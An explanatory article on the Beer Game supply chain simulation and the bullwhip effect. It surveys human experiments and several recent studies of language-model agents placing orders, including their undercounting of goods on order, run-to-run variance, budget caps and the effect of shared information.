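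The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory, which brews the beer. Each week, each player decides how many cases to order or brew. In the usual version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, the shipment takes two more weeks to arrive, and brewing takes three. A player pays 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case it owes its customer but cannot ship. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on.

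### How one step becomes a wave

Suppose a retailer has 12 cases in stock and has been ordering four a week. The wholesaler always ships in full, and each order arrives four weeks later. Customers now start to buy eight a week. Each week, the retailer receives goods, serves its customers, and then places an order.

Retailer A orders what customers just bought, plus however many cases its stock is below 12. Retailer B also counts the goods already on order, and orders enough to bring the two to a total of 44 cases, which is 12 in stock plus four weeks of sales.

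| Week | A's stock | A's order | B's stock | B's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | -4 | 24 | -4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Retailer B fills the gap with one large order and then matches demand. Retailer A orders for the same shortage week after week, because nothing it ordered has arrived yet. In six weeks A orders 56 cases more than customers buy, while B orders 16 more. A's stock climbs to 52 cases, and A orders nothing for eight weeks, until its shelves are nearly empty again. By week 18 it has a backlog of 12 cases and orders 32, more than at its first peak. Players who learn from out-of-date feedback overshoot in a similar way.

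Even retailer B sends a misleading signal up the chain. Customer demand has risen from four cases to eight, but the wholesaler sees an order of 24. If the wholesaler treats 24 as the new level of demand, it orders 104 cases, 24 to replace what it ships and 80 to cover an extra 20 a week for four weeks. A more cautious wholesaler that raises its forecast by only 36% of the jump still orders about 53. This growth in order swings from the retailer to the factory is called the bullwhip effect.

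In the full game, suppliers also run out of stock. When a player's large order empties its supplier's stock, deliveries slow down, so the player sees a worse shortage and orders even more. The shortage looks like an outside event to the player, although the player helped cause it.

### How people play

Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 teams of four players, drawn from students and executives, over 36 weeks. The teams' costs averaged 2,028 dollars, compared with 204 dollars for a simple ordering rule with its best possible settings. Sterman found those settings by simulating the actual demand, which the players did not know in advance, so the teams could not have closed the whole gap.

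Teams still play this supply chain game badly. At a session that MIT News covered, one team's unfilled orders grew from 8 cases to 152 in nine counts, and the average team spent about 2,000 dollars.

Sterman then fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions:

$$O_t = \max\big(0,\; F_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta L_t)\big).$$

Here $O_t$ is the order, $F_t$ is the player's forecast of incoming orders, $S_t$ is its stock minus its backlog, and $L_t$ is the quantity it has ordered but not yet received. $S'$ is a target, and $\alpha$ is the share of the gap to that target that the player tries to close each week. The weight $\beta$ is the share of goods on order that the player counts. A player with $\beta = 1$ counts them as if they were already in stock, while one with $\beta = 0$ ignores them, as retailer A does.

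The average weight on cases on order was 0.34, so ten cases on order reduced a player's next order only as much as 3.4 cases in stock did. The average player closed 26% of the gap each week and moved their forecast 36% of the way towards the latest order. On average, the rule explained about 71% of the variation in a player's orders.

Customer demand rose once during the game, to eight cases, and stayed there. When Sterman later asked the players to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that rose far above eight cases and then fell back, and most blamed outside events for their troubles. The players' own orders had caused the wave, but each player saw only the orders reaching their own position, and those looked like changing demand.

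### Causes that need no mistake

Some of the amplification may come from sensible decisions. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang traced the bullwhip effect to four causes that can arise even if every firm acts in its own interest:

- **Forecasting.** A firm that raises its forecast also needs more goods on the way, as retailer B did.
- **Batching.** A firm that orders once a month to save on transport gives its supplier one large order and several empty weeks.
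- **Rationing.** If a supplier short of goods divides them in proportion to orders, a buyer that needs ten cases has reason to ask for twenty.
- **Prices.** Buyers stock up during a discount and then stop buying.

Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue tested this account in 2006 by removing all four causes from the game. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases, and every player knew its distribution. Orders did not need to come in batches, no stock had to be rationed, and prices stayed constant. The bullwhip effect remained, and Croson and Donohue attributed it partly to players undercounting the goods on order. People therefore produce swings even without the causes Lee and colleagues identified, though those causes can add to the swings in real supply chains.

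### Language models in all four roles

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, repeated Croson and Donohue's version with language models in every role. They used DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and ran each arrangement 32 times for 20 rounds. When one model played all four roles, the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. The models also undercounted the goods on order in every arrangement.

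The models typically played like people but placed fewer extreme orders. Without shared information, the median order variance was 12 to 23 for the models, and 20 and 31 for people in two university replications. The mean variance was 29 to 58 for the models, but 8,434 and 1,148 for people, because a few of them placed extreme orders.

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (November 2026), Joo, Cheon and Lee tested newer models on ten 40-day sequences of customer demand. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol each ran all four companies, with a separate agent for each company. The prompt never mentioned the Beer Game, which a model could know from its training data. For comparison, the researchers used a rule that, like retailer B, orders enough to bring stock plus goods on order up to a fixed total. They also estimated how much each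 agent reduced its orders for a case on order relative to a case in stock, which corresponds to Sterman's $\beta$.

| Who orders | Weight on goods on order | Extra cost over the reference rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 77% |
| Rule with Sterman's average settings | 34% | 116% |

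The costs are for games without a typhoon. Sonnet 5.5 ordered more at the retailer and the factory when more goods were already on their way, whereas a careful player would order less. Opus 5.5 counted goods on order about as well as GPT-6.2 Sol but had higher costs because it held more stock, so undercounting those goods was not the only weakness. The last row applies a rule fitted to people in a different version of the game, so it only roughly estimates how people would have done here.

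None of the four models produced the bullwhip effect in these games. Their orders varied less than customer demand at every stage, whereas under the rule with Sterman's settings the factory's orders varied 3.8 times as much as demand. Jiang and colleagues' models faced the same kind of demand and the same delays, but their orders varied more than demand. The newer models may be better, but they also had a different goal. Joo and colleagues asked them to minimise the cost of the whole chain, while Jiang and colleagues had each agent minimise its own cost.

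A model's risk preference also affects the size of the swings. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. When the companies could not see each other's stock, the risk-averse agents produced the largest swings, because each kept ordering extra for safety, and the risk-neutral agents produced the smallest.

### The same game, played again

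Average costs can hide how much results differ from one game to the next. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had each model run the whole chain 30 times for 25 weeks, with identical prompts and demand, and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Supply chain costs were 33% lower with GPT-5 mini than with the student teams, and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. Costs with earlier models were about twice the students'.

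| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The differences between runs were small at the retailer and grew over time and towards the factory. They appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changing demand cannot explain them. A model that orders one case too many changes its own stock and its supplier's orders, and later decisions depend on both.

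Long and colleagues tried to remove the randomness by having the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but the swings remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, so further samples repeat the same mistakes.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found even larger differences in a similar chain where customers do not wait for out-of-stock goods. Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each ran all four companies for 12 rounds with three sequences of demand. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, and those of the company at the far end of the chain varied 13 to 179 times as much. When Amar reran GPT-6 Luna on the same sequences, the factor for the last company rose from 8 to 134 in one case. There were only three games per condition, and a fire at the supplier appeared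 to barely affect the factory's swings in the first set of games but to multiply them by about six in the second.

Much of this amplification came from batching. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then ordered in bulk, although placing an order cost nothing extra. Some of the empty orders in the first round of games were failed calls to the model, which the software counted as orders of zero. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. Amar reran the games with fewer failures.

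### One model among fixed rules

Language models play every role in all these experiments, so each agent's results depend on the others' mistakes. *EnterpriseBench*, by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives a model only the retailer's role. The other three companies react to the retailer using fixed rules that the model does not know, which leaves a single-agent problem with delays. The benchmark measures how well a model orders, but cannot show whether several models would make each other's swings worse.

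Yang and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting a model or combining several copies of it over 25 rounds. A method in which copies discuss the decision did best with DeepSeek-V3, where costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100, but worst with GPT-4.1, where they ranged from 30,900 to 54,700. These costs can't be compared directly with those of Long and colleagues, which are on a different scale.

Jiang and colleagues also tested mixed teams, in which one stronger model joined three weaker ones. As wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, the stronger model lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total. It still saw only its own position and undercounted the goods on order. As retailer, the only role that sees customer demand, it helped a little. A model that does well on its own may therefore harm a team that shares no information.

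### Sharing information

Showing every player more of the chain should help each one tell a change in customer demand from a neighbour's overreaction. In Jiang and colleagues' games, showing every agent all the stocks and backlogs lowered order variance for all four models and cut the cost of a GPT-5 chain from 567 to 412. People benefited less reliably. Their median variance fell in both university replications, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

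The experiment changed the agents' goal along with their information, so the models' gain is probably not due to the information alone. The prompt with shared information also told the agents to make "globally optimal decisions", while the other prompt told them to rely on their own position.

Long and colleagues varied the information the agents received. Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels and goods on order usually helps people, but it helped the models little and often increased the swings.

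Shared information can also make every agent react at once. In Joo and colleagues' typhoon games, an importer replaced the distributor, and the port between it and the factory might close for three days. All four companies received a warning of a 50% chance of closure and an update four days later. The reference rule did slightly better by adding a few extra cases at the importer, the only company the port supplied directly. The models also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, and three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra as a rule that covered the expected shortage.

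The warning raised the average cost for all four models, even when the port did close. The rise was clear only for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which paid more in all ten demand sequences. Sonnet's wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and its importer kept ordering goods that could not arrive until the port reopened. When the update said the storm was coming and the port closed, the importer's backlog tripled. Buffers of the same size under the reference rule would have cost 23 to 37, compared with Sonnet's 169, so most of the extra cost came from where and when Sonnet ordered.

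### Guardrails and training

Guardrails limit the damage from such overreactions without teaching a model to order better. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at a budget based on twice total customer demand. This cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they report savings of 3% in one comparison and 22% in another, where the cap also halved the variation between runs. A designer needs a fair idea of future demand to set such a cap, because agents cannot respond to a real rise in demand if it is too tight.

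Long and colleagues trained one model on all four roles in simulated games with random demand. The training raised the probability of orders that led to lower costs than the same agent's orders in the same week of other games. The best version judged each order by that agent's own costs from that week to the end of the game. The trained model cut the average cost by 40%.

Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs did worse than no training. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need feedback about the whole system. But the best version of their shared model also used each agent's own costs as its reward. It differed in that one model learned from every position in the chain, so the benefit may have come from the pooled experience.

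### Blaming the wrong decision

Players in Sterman's experiment blamed outside demand. When people have several AI advisers, they may instead correct the wrong part of their own strategy. Parakh and Feigh (2026) tested this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval battle game and analysing six games from each of 26 people.

Each player had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to send to defence and another how many to attack, and the player decided. Scores changed during play, but each aircraft affected the game for minutes afterwards, so the final result reflected a sequence of choices.

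Parakh and Feigh classified each game by how the player defended and whether they attacked early or late, then looked at what the player changed in the next game. The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered much less, so a player who had found the cause of a bad result would have changed the defence.

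After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late but kept the same defence, while after a good game they mostly kept their timing. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). After heavy losses, players also moved towards more defensive strategies, although riskier ones would have scored better. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution and suggest that players linked losing with too little defence and so held aircraft back.

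The moves alone do not show whom the players blamed. A player might hold aircraft back out of caution while believing the defence adviser was at fault. The researchers asked players after each game whether either adviser had made a completely wrong suggestion, but did not analyse the answers. No group received immediate feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the delay. The difficulty also changed from game to game, so a bad score sometimes reflected a stronger enemy more than the player's decisions.
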